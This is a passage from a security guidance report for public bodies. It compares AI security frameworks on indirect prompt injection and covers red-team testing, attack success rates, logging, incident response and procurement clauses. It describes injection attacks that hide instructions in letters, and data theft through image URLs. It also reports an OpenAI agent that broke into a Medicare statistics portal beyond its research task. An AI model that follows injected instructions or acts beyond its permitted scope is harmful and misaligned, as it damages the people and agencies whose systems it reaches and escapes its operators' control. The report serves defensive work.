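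The row on excessive agency covers that decision. Its advice to developers is to restrict an AI component's functions, permissions and autonomy to what is absolutely necessary, and to require human approval for all actions. The approval requirement goes further than the joint guidance of May 2026, which reserves human approval mainly for high-stakes actions, and it would remove much of the benefit of an assistant that books appointments.

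Covering an attack path usually takes controls from more than one row of SAFE-AI's table. The six controls for indirect prompt injection would have done little about the last steps of EchoLeak, in which the data left through an image URL. The relevant control, AC-04 on information flow, is in the row on the disclosure of sensitive information. The team should therefore look up every step of a path, not just the entry point.

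#### What an interview can prove

SAFE-AI gives a fill-in-the-blank model answer for each interview question. When an assessor asks which mechanisms scan for indirect prompt injection, the model answer is that "[malicious code protection mechanisms]" are in place. An office can fill in the blank with the name of a newly bought product without showing that the product is switched on or works on the office's letters. Interviews are a good way to find missing controls, but an assessor who wants to know whether a control works should also inspect the settings and try an attack.

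If the office rented its model from a cloud supplier, it would share many controls with that supplier. Kressel and colleagues advise organisations to record which parts of each control they inherit and which they must carry out themselves. For input validation, the supplier might filter known attacks while the office strips invisible text from letters. Without a record, each may assume the other is doing both tasks.

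Kressel and colleagues are unusually frank in the residual risk column. They say the controls can only be partly effective because hostile text can come from any data source the organisation doesn't control. They add that a prompt may exploit unknown flaws without looking malicious. The office can then accept the risk, or remove functions until the risk is small enough to accept.

### NIST's control overlays

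A control overlay is a selection from a general catalogue of controls, adjusted for one kind of system. NIST began its overlays for AI, the COSIS project (formerly COSAiS), with a concept paper in August 2025. They cover five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on an LLM
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
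- developing AI systems.

Only the predictive use case has detailed text so far. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline for a January workshop, applies the overlay to two workflows. In one, a model reads sensor data, predicts equipment failures and creates maintenance work orders, much like the generator case in the guidance on operational technology. In the other, a model scans CVs and predicts which job applicants will succeed. Either model may run on the organisation's own machines or in a supplier's cloud.

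NIST starts from the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues and matches them to controls in SP 800-53. It lists the controls it assumes the organisation already has, then tailors the matched controls to the use case. Tailoring can mean changing the requirement, filling in a value that SP 800-53 leaves open, or explaining how the control applies to AI.

The outline extends least privilege (AC-06) from people to machines. It suggests giving training pipelines, the services that run the model and the agents that monitor it separate identities, and limiting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The maintenance model's training program could then read repair records but not issue work orders.

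The catalogue lets each organisation decide how often to scan for vulnerabilities (RA-05). NIST's outline recommends scanning when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. An operator that retrains its model every month would have to decide whether each retraining is a significant change.

SC-07(10), the control on preventing data theft, is not in the moderate baseline, so an ordinary federal system might lack it. The outline adds it because attackers can use stolen information about a model to plan better attacks. The outline also suggests testing whether an attacker who inserts data into the model can use it to extract more data.

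#### How much the tailoring changes

The outline covers 11 controls, six of which are outside the moderate baseline. It changes none of their requirements. It fills in a value only for vulnerability scanning and adds only explanation to the other ten, often worded as "organizations consider". An assessor can check whether an organisation scans after each significant change more easily than whether it has considered something.

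For the control on detecting unauthorised commands, SI-03(08), the outline suggests examining incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That may be reasonable for a predictive model that expects numbers from sensors. But David C of the UK's NCSC called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous for LLMs, and NIST would do well to leave it out of the generative overlay.

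NIST also assumes that an organisation has already implemented the whole moderate baseline. A large federal agency may have done so, but a small water company may not have, and the overlay would then omit protections the company lacks. NIST has said it will revisit this assumption after hearing from users.

#### What is still missing

NIST plans five reports. IR 8605 will explain the method, and IR 8605A to 8605D will contain the overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, developers and agents. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two by 30 June 2026, the end of its third fiscal quarter. The project's web page, updated on 20 October, still listed the January outline as the newest document. The remaining drafts are due in 2026 and 2027, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

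A public body that runs an LLM assistant or an agent therefore has no overlay to apply, even though these systems face the most prompt injection risk. In the meantime, it can follow the outline's method and use SAFE-AI's tables.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework describes the results an organisation should aim for and leaves the choice of controls open, while a profile of it sets priorities for one sector or technology. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, is the preliminary draft of the AI profile, numbered IR 8596. Its three parts cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks carried out with AI. Managers could use the profile to decide what to fund first, and engineers would use an overlay for the details.

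NIST released the draft on 16 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026), and took comments until 30 January 2026. It held three online working sessions in April and May. In November, the renamed project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". An operator can use the draft to plan, but should expect the priorities to change.

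### How a British mapping became a European standard

The UK took about 19 months to go from a draft code to a European standard. In 2024, DSIT commissioned several studies of AI cyber security. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems, collected recommendations for dealing with the risks, and Queen's University Belfast reviewed existing research and guidance. DSIT drew on this work for a draft code of practice with 12 principles, which it published for public consultation in May 2024.

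Most respondents supported the plan to publish a voluntary code and then turn it into an international standard. DSIT published the final Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, adding a thirteenth principle on disposing of data and models at the end of a system's life. A separate implementation guide explains how to apply the code.

The UK took the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI published it as a technical specification in April 2025, with 13 principles and 72 detailed items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. National standards bodies then voted on a revised version, and ETSI adopted it as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025.

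ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) began as a voluntary code, and its definition of end-users still refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects of developers. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Estonia's version was valid from 31 December 2025, according to EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A European Standard is not binding by itself, but laws and contracts can refer to it.

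#### The 13 principles

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats and risks<br>2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate |
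| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

ETSI assigns most of the duties to developers, system operators (who deploy and maintain a system) and data custodians (who control the data). One organisation can have several roles. The benefits office adapted an open model, runs the assistant and controls the claimants' data, so it has all three.

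#### Requirements and recommendations

In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223, 49 contain at least one "shall". Many of these are specific enough to check:

- All three groups shall keep an inventory of their assets, including how the assets depend on each other.
- Developers and operators shall give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess the risk of those permissions.
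- Developers shall release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can verify them.
- Developers shall document where public training data came from and how they used it.
- Developers and operators shall repeat evaluations of any released model they intend to use.
- Operators shall log the actions of the system and its users.

An assessor could ask the benefits office for the inventory and compare it with the accounts on the office's servers. The requirement to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is much harder to assess, because no system built on an LLM withstands all of them and the standard sets no threshold for passing. For cases like this, an assessor would need ETSI's separate specification on assessing conformity.

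The other 23 provisions are only recommendations, including some very important ones. The standard requires operators to keep logs but only recommends analysing them, so an operator could comply without anyone reading the logs. It also only recommends that developers run new security tests after a major update, the kind of change that led to the failure of the charity chatbot Tessa. Using independent security testers and being able to restore a known good state are recommendations too.

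Principle 3 requires developers to tell operators about any threat they cannot resolve, and operators to tell end-users. This requirement suits prompt injection well. The benefits office would have to warn claimants that a letter from someone else could mislead the assistant. The warning wouldn't stop an attack, but a claimant who knew of the danger might check their payment details.

### The French and German principles

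Germany's BSI and France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, applied the idea of zero trust to LLMs in a joint paper. A zero trust system checks each request from a user, device or program, even if it comes from inside the network. ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* dates the paper to 11 August 2025.

The paper has six principles, according to Uniandes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, an entry in a Colombian university's register of AI policies. The agencies don't prescribe particular technologies, and the principles are not mandatory. At the benefits office, they could lead to measures like these:

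- Authentication and authorisation: the case database checks the claimant's identity and the assistant's permissions on every request.
- Restrictions on input and output: one program strips hidden text from letters, and another removes links to outside websites from answers.
- Sandboxing: the software that opens letters runs in isolation, without access to the network.
- Monitoring, reporting and controlling: staff receive alerts about unusual actions and can switch the assistant off.
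- Threat intelligence: the team follows new ATLAS releases and warnings about the software it uses.
- Awareness: caseworkers learn to check the original letter when a summary looks odd.

ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a short official summary, emphasises limited access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions. Human supervision matters here because the hidden instructions arrive through an honest claimant's login, so identity checks would not catch them. Input restrictions might catch the hidden text, and a person reviewing the change of account might stop the payment.

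### Indirect prompt injection in three frameworks

SAFE-AI, the ETSI standard and the French and German principles all recommend limiting what an AI system can access, checking what goes into it and monitoring what it does. They differ mainly in how directly they address the attack and in what they recommend for output and human approval.

| | SAFE-AI | ETSI standard | French and German principles |
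|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the attack | Has its own row with six controls | Appears only in the introduction | Falls under evasion attacks |
| Access | Least privilege | Only the permissions the system needs (required) | Limited access rights, checked on each request |
| Input | Validation and scanning | Checks and sanitisation (required) | Restrictions |
| Output | Covered in a different row, on disclosure | Developers check that outputs give users no unintended influence (recommended) | Restrictions |
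| Human approval | For all actions, in the row on excessive agency | A capability for human oversight (recommended) | For critical decisions |

SAFE-AI selects 100 controls but leaves out SI-15 (output filtering), although a better filter on Copilot's links would have blocked the route EchoLeak used to extract data. NIST's January outline lists SI-15 as a candidate for the predictive overlay. A team that uses SAFE-AI should probably add SI-15.

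The ETSI standard is vaguest about input. It requires checks on data and inputs "when designing the model" and again when developers revise the model. This wording fits training data better than letters that arrive once the system is in use, so an office could argue that it had met the requirement without ever checking a claimant's upload. The standard's requirement on permissions has the same gap as SAFE-AI's question about least privilege.

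Agencies also use different terms for the same attack. In November 2025, the BSI published a further guide on what it calls evasion attacks on LLMs. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* describes these as malicious instructions hidden in websites, emails or code files, which most other agencies would call indirect prompt injection. A team that merges several frameworks into one register could easily list the attack twice, or assume that a control against altered photographs also covers hidden text.

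The BSI's guide recommends filters, careful prompt design and organisational measures, but warns that there is no "single bullet proof solution". MITRE reached much the same view in SAFE-AI, and ETSI notes that AI systems remain at higher risk even after an operator applies controls. But neither SAFE-AI nor the ETSI standard specifies how many injected instructions a system may let through, so each operator has to set its own limit. One successful injection in a hundred might be tolerable for an assistant that can only explain the rules, but it would not be for one that can redirect payments.

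### Does AI need its own controls?

Some security specialists think that public bodies mostly need to apply ordinary controls to AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes SP 800-53 as a foundation for managing AI risks by "methods similar to those required for any type of software". TechRadar's opinion article *Zero Trust* argues that LLMs and agents make established zero trust methods more necessary. A practical argument for this approach is that agencies already have staff, tools and assessors for the existing controls, and a separate system for AI would compete with them for money and attention.

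SAFE-AI offers some support for this view. According to its table, 78 of its 100 controls already belong to the moderate baseline, including all six for indirect prompt injection. The attacks on Ray and Langflow also support it, because timely patching and restricted network access would have stopped many of them.

Others think AI is different enough to need separate treatment. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* reports that the ETSI standard treats AI as a distinct category of technology for security. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, by the security company NCC Group, gives a technical reason for doing so, which is that an LLM cannot reliably separate instructions from data. It concludes that the functions available to the model should therefore change with the data it receives.

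Ordinary access control usually gives a program a set of permissions that it keeps until an administrator changes them. Under NCC Group's approach, by contrast, the benefits office's assistant could move an appointment while it had read only the office's own documents, but would lose that ability once it opened a letter from outside. David C similarly advises reducing a model's privileges to those of the author of the text it reads. The office could record either rule under AC-06, but an assessor who knew only conventional software would be unlikely to ask for it.

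Kressel and colleagues give another example of an old rule with an unfamiliar application, the decades-old rule that confidential information should not move to a less protected system. Developers normally build software on a test server, then move it to the live system, and may copy it back without much concern. But a model that has learned from live case files may contain personal data, and copying it to the test server could leak that data. Staff who think of the model as software may not realise that the rule applies.

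The two positions are therefore closer than they sound. Counting shared control codes understates how much AI differs from other systems, because the same code can stand for quite different work. But much of the ETSI standard, despite its separate title, consists of familiar measures such as inventories, access control, updates and logs. The general catalogue, SP 800-53, also already includes some fairly specialised methods, such as differential privacy (SI-19(06)) and "tainting" (SI-20), which SAFE-AI uses to help an organisation discover whether someone has stolen its model. NIST has also asked whether its overlays need controls that the catalogue lacks, so it has not ruled out adding some.

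Most public bodies should put ordinary security controls in place first. An office with an unpatched Langflow server gains little from a sophisticated prompt-injection filter, because an attacker can take over the server without manipulating the model. Once the ordinary controls are in place, the office needs people who understand AI to decide how to apply each control to its own system. New codes would help less with prompt injection and backdoors, mainly because nobody has a reliable defence to put in the catalogue.

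Neither SAFE-AI nor the ETSI standard reports how much its controls reduce successful attacks, so an operator that can afford only three of the six controls for prompt injection has to choose based on its own attack paths.

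## Testing, monitoring and incident reporting

Catalogues of security controls rarely include figures for how well the controls work, so a public body has to test its own systems. The tests also show whether its map of the attack surface is right. The body then has to keep monitoring for changes, and it needs a way to receive reports of incidents that its staff did not notice.

### Three kinds of test

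In a penetration test, specialists spend a fixed time looking for weaknesses in an agreed set of systems and report which ones they could exploit. A red team exercise starts from a goal instead. The benefits office might ask a red team to get one payment sent to the wrong account by any route, without warning the staff who watch for intrusions. AI developers use "red teaming" more loosely, for any organised attempt to make a model misbehave.

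In an automated evaluation, a program runs a fixed set of attacks and counts how many succeed. AgentDojo, developed by researchers at ETH Zurich, is a widely used example. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the benchmark measures both how well an agent completes its tasks and how well it resists prompt injection. Both figures matter, because an assistant that refused to open any letter would resist every attack hidden in one but could not process the letters it receives.

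| Test | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | A server open to the internet, or unpatched software | Hidden text in a letter, if the contract covers only servers and networks |
| Red team exercise | Small weaknesses that add up to a serious one, and alerts that staff ignore | Paths the team did not try, since it may stop at the first that works |
| Automated evaluation | Differences between one version of a system and the next | Attacks that nobody has added to the test set |

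If a tester gets from a complaint form to the retrieval store and the map shows no such connection, the map is wrong. If a tester fails to follow a path on the map, that is weaker evidence of an error, because the tester may have lacked time or skill. The office can also ask testers to work without seeing the map, then compare the paths they find with those on it. If six of the eight paths they find are already on the map, it covers roughly three quarters of the paths such testers can find.

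Testing can produce many successful attacks and still miss other weaknesses. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger number of successes may be one attack repeated, and reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. If 2,000 test letters all succeed by posing as a message from the office manager, the office has found one weakness and should count it once.

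Testers now use AI agents too, which is risky near a live waterworks or payment system. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to use AI for red teaming only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. AI models had already exceeded their scope in July, when OpenAI's models left the bounds of their own test. An operator can let such agents attack a copy of its system and have people test the live one.

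### How often attacks on agents succeed

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published tests of how often an attacker could hijack an AI agent through text the agent reads. The institute's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the method. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

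The agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. Its tasks in AgentDojo were set in four simulated environments: an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging app Slack. Each scenario combined a legitimate user task with a hostile instruction hidden in the data, and an attack succeeded if the agent carried out that instruction.

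The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the US and UK institutes then designed new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the workspace tasks and testing them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. Because the model was the same, the whole difference came from the attackers' effort.

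The institute also tested five hostile tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each attack. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost never all fail, so some attacks must have failed for reasons that repetition does little to overcome.

#### Figures from 2026

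Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. About a year after the first tests, the institute helped to analyse a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer.

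At least one attack succeeded against every model, but models faced about 19,000 attempts each on average, so this reveals little about success rates. The differences between models are more useful to a public body choosing one. Some models were much easier to hijack than others, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. An office that picks a less resistant model is therefore exposed to attacks developed against more resistant ones.

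According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct prompt injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the scores are the share of attacks the model resisted, indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones (2.87% compared with 0.01%). The indirect figure matters more for the benefits office because its assistant reads letters from strangers.

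In a review of 100 AI agents already in use, only 11% withstood a single hostile document, Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported in June. Agents that write code or operate a computer were the most exposed. The 11% is a share of products, so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's figure, which counts attacks on one model. But a public body buys a product, with its permissions and connections, and a good score for the underlying model may be a poor guide to the security of that product.

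Attack success rates of zero also need careful interpretation. The security company PromptArmor tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others miss, but if its claim is correct, a buyer who relied on any other benchmark would have recorded an attack success rate of zero for a model that attackers can hijack.

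Another result of zero successful attacks came from a system's design. In October, Peters-Gill and colleagues reported this result for Multi-CaMeL, a safeguard for agents that pass work to each other, on a benchmark called MultiAgentDojo. According to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark*, average task success on a separate benchmark was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards applied to each agent individually. Many offices would accept that reduction. It is not yet known whether the result holds against new attacks designed for this safeguard, like those the US and UK institutes designed for Claude.

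### Why a low average rate can still be unsafe

Suppose the benefits office tests its assistant with 1,000 letters containing hostile instructions, and the assistant follows the instructions in ten of them, a rate of 1%. The office might accept this result if those ten instructions were minor, such as changing the tone of the answer. But if only ten of the 1,000 letters contained instructions to change a bank account, and the assistant followed all ten, the overall rate would still be 1% even though the most harmful attack had succeeded every time.

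CAISI recommends assessing each hostile task separately. Of its five tasks, running a malicious program had a high success rate and could enable many further attacks. Stealing and deleting a user's largest files succeeded less often, but the harm would still be serious enough to need attention.

Attackers can also try again and reuse whatever works, so even a low success rate can lead to many successful attacks, as the formula for ranking attack paths shows. At a rate of 2.87%, about 29 of every 1,000 hostile letters would succeed.

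Attacks may occasionally succeed in use even if none succeeds in testing. If 1% of attack letters succeed, about one in 20 tests of 300 such letters would still show no successes. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the office would need to test about 30,000 letters without a success, and the result would apply only to letters like those in the test. The office could hardly run such a test after every update, which is another reason to remove the assistant's ability to change accounts.

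### What to log

Suppose a claimant's payments have gone to a stranger. The log shows that the assistant changed the account at 10:14 with a valid key, during a session that the claimant had opened. Nothing looks wrong, just as with the procurement agent in the joint guidance. To find the cause, staff also need to know what the model had read. A useful log would therefore record:

- who opened the session and which agent acted
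- the versions of the model, system prompt and tools
- a reference to every document, retrieved passage and memory in the model's input
- every tool call and its details, including calls that the system refused
- who approved the action and what they saw when they did so.

Staff could use these records to trace the change to a letter and then find every other session in which the system read the same text. If the office keeps the original letter, logging a reference to it is better than logging a copy, because this keeps claimants' medical details out of the log.

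CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about intrusions using AI agents, advises organisations to move logs to a separate, tamper-protected platform. This also helps when an organisation's own agent causes the incident, because a copy remains if the agent deletes the firewall logs.

#### Why the logs are hard to read

Agents produce far more records than people can read. If 2,000 claimants use the assistant each day and each conversation produces 15 entries, an official spending five seconds on each entry would need nearly 42 hours to read one day's log. The model's own explanation of its steps can speed up the review, but it may not accurately reflect why the agent acted.

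Programs that look for unusual behaviour can narrow the search. However, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that such programs learn what normal activity looks like, so they may miss an attacker who works under a trusted agent's identity. Rules aimed at particular harms can catch some of what these programs miss. The benefits office could raise an alert whenever a claimant's payment account changes after an uploaded letter is read, or when several claimants' payments start going to the same account. An official reviewing conversations one at a time would miss the second pattern.

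CISA suggests watching for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. The office also needs to test the monitoring by staging a forbidden action and checking whether an alert arrives, because a year without alerts could mean either that nothing forbidden happened or that the monitoring missed it.

### When to redraw the map

As well as reviewing the map every year, a team should revisit it after any of these events.

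| Event | What may have changed | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Which injections work, and how readily the model uses its tools | Rerun the automated evaluation and compare the results for each kind of harm |
| New tool | What a successful injection can do | Draw paths to the tool from every source of text the model reads |
| New data source | Who can put text in front of the model | Find out who can write to the source, then test attacks that start there |
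| Retirement | Who is still watching the system | Revoke its keys, secure or delete its copies, and find anything that still depends on it |
| Incident, near miss or surprising test result | What the team believes an attacker can do | Add the path and look for the same weakness in other systems |

Teams should examine each new tool or data source together with those the assistant already uses. In March, the benefits office might approve a tool that sends text messages, when the assistant reads only official documents. In June, it might add a folder of public complaints to the retrieval store. Each change could pass its own review, but together they would let a stranger send messages in the office's name by hiding instructions in a complaint.

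A supplier may update a rented model without the office noticing. The office can check for such changes by running the same small set of test letters through the model every week. A sudden shift in the results would be a reason to investigate, even if the supplier has not announced an update.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Its task was to research medical spending, and nobody had told it to break into the site. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

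The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service's server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or credentials, or deleted anything. According to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company later named four Australian agencies that its models had accessed in June.

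| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff and penetration testers confirm the vulnerability, and the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate |
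| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator have heard |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

The date for the signals directorate and the last entry come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

The email came 12 weeks after the break-in, and for about the first eight of those weeks OpenAI had not recorded the incident. The remaining four-week delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation and then give a detailed account, but has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short early warning would have allowed Services Australia to fix a vulnerability that anyone else could have exploited in the meantime.

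Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and on 6 October it admitted to Australian lawmakers that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

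*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, also found fault with the government. It concludes that the government's incident processes work well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise something this new. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One is to consider legislation requiring AI developers to report such incidents within a set time.

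#### What a map of the agency's own AI would have missed

The target was a statistics portal, and the AI belonged to a foreign company. Services Australia would have had no reason to list the portal in a register of its AI systems, so a map built only from that register would have missed the whole attack path.

A conventional list of internet-facing systems should have included the portal, but a team might well have ranked it low because criminals can't easily sell health spending statistics. Teams often estimate the likelihood of an attack by considering who would profit from it. This works badly for an agent that chooses targets to suit a research task nobody at the agency knows about. When one agency's defences blocked the agent, it moved on to another agency with related data.

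The inbox for tip-offs also contributed to the problem. Checking it once a day may be enough for most reports from the public, but a day and a half is a long time during an active attack. A team that includes this channel in its attack surface map can ask who reads it at night and who can judge whether a report is genuine. If the agency used an LLM to sort the messages, the inbox would become a new entry point for prompt injection.

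Staff who see strange requests arriving at a server cannot tell whether a criminal or a runaway agent sent them. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, in breach of its operator's controls. By that definition, OpenAI had a control incident, while Services Australia had an ordinary cyber security incident. A hijacked agent would not count, because an attacker instructed it through hidden text. These distinctions help investigators later, but in the first hours a victim's response plan should start from what is happening to its systems.

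The three US agencies' guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test agents, though the agencies do ask these organisations to coordinate with affected parties and notify the government. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The Medicare case partly supports this argument, because Services Australia depended on OpenAI to discover the incident, investigate it and choose when to report it.

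To fix this, a public body could keep one inventory of all its systems, mark which of them contain AI, and assess what an outside agent could do on each internet-facing system. It doesn't need to enter every website in its AI register. PM&C similarly tells agencies to assess how autonomous threats may change targets and attack paths, to retire old technology and to limit what they expose to the internet. The flaw in the portal was conventional, and an ordinary penetration test might have found it.

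### Containing faster intrusions

Criminals and other attackers now use agents deliberately. According to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), CISA's alert of 30 November concerns programs in which LLM-driven agents automate stages of an attack. The agency has responded to "numerous" such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, but gives no count.

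These attackers use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as before. They work faster, reach more organisations and try more paths. The paths on a public body's map therefore stay the same, but some are more likely to be used, especially tedious ones that a human attacker would have given up on. A team that gave a path a low score because it took many tedious steps should score it again.

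CISA advises organisations to name people who may carry out preapproved and tested containment actions, and to rehearse their response plans. Suppose an intruder needs 20 minutes to get from a web server to the benefits office's case files. An alert reaches the duty analyst after five minutes, but disconnecting the server requires a manager's permission, which takes an hour at night. The office loses the files even though its monitoring worked. In *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, Eddy (2026) also identifies advance authorisation as a main point of the advice. The FBI followed a day later with a six-step programme called Countershift, which is partly meant to get reports of intrusions to responders sooner.

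An attacker who knows what triggers fast containment can use it to cause an outage. The actions that staff may take without approval should therefore be small and easy to undo, such as revoking one key or isolating one server. In a waterworks, where cutting off a controller can be dangerous, engineers need to test each action on a copy of the plant before anyone uses it on the real one.

CISA also tells teams to practise preserving evidence, including the contents of a machine's memory. Taking a server off the network usually preserves that evidence, but restarting the server may destroy it. At the benefits office, a night analyst could cut the assistant's access to the case database and leave the server running for investigators. Claimants could still ask about the rules, but they would have to wait until morning to book an appointment.

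## Procurement requirements and contract terms

Many public bodies have their best chance to influence the security of their AI when they buy it, because the contract settles most of what they can do with a system the supplier runs. A night analyst can cut the benefits office's assistant off from the case database because the office runs both. If a supplier ran the assistant, the analyst might have to ring a help desk. Unless the contract said otherwise, the supplier would also decide which logs the office could see and whether the office could test the assistant with hostile letters.

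Few public bodies build their own models, and even GOV.UK Chat uses a third-party one. Before signing a contract, a buyer can compare suppliers and reject any of them. Switching later takes time and money, and the buyer usually has to deal with any weakness the contract does not cover. The supplier may fix it, charge for the fix, or reply that the product works as described. NCSC-IE lists procurement support among the kinds of help its survey respondents valued most.

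### From a threat to a contract term

Suppose the benefits office decides to replace its assistant with a supplier's product. It can address each serious threat on its map at four stages of the purchase. In the tender, the office asks how the supplier deals with the threat and scores the answer. It also sets a pass-or-fail requirement and excludes any bid that does not meet it. A contract clause then makes the supplier's promise binding and sets out what happens if the supplier breaks it. Finally, the office runs an acceptance test on the product before paying for it.

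Scored security questions are not enough for the worst threats, because a bidder can make up for a low security score on price and quality. Suppose price counts for 60 points, quality for 30 and security for 10. A bid that scores 55, 28 and 0 has a total of 83, and it beats a more secure bid that scores 45, 27 and 10, a total of 82.

A pass-or-fail requirement must also be achievable for an honest supplier. No system built on an LLM resists every prompt injection, so a requirement to resist them all would exclude careful suppliers and favour those willing to exaggerate.

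| Stage | Hidden instructions in letters | Flaw in a component | Change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender question | What can the assistant still do after reading an outsider's letter, and which program enforces the limit? | Which models and software packages do you use, and how quickly did you fix the last three serious flaws in them? | Who decides when the model changes, and how long can we keep the old one? |
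| Pass-or-fail requirement | The assistant cannot change payment accounts | The supplier provides a bill of materials and keeps it up to date | The office can test a new model before it goes live |
| Acceptance test | A tester tries to change an account with the assistant's key and gets an error | An assessor compares a test copy with the list and finds nothing missing | The supplier switches a test copy to another model and back |

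The contract clauses below are examples. A lawyer would need to fit them to local law and to the rest of the contract.

#### Hidden instructions

> The Supplier shall ensure that no credential available to the Assistant permits a change to a payment account. A program outside the model shall enforce this limit. The Buyer may test the limit at any time. If a test fails, the Supplier shall suspend the Assistant's access to the case database until a repeat test succeeds.

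The clause does not mention prompt injection, so the parties cannot argue about whether a particular letter contained one. But the clause does not stop hidden text from making the assistant display a false phone number. The office can test for that only with a sample of hostile letters, and it has to choose the pass mark carefully.

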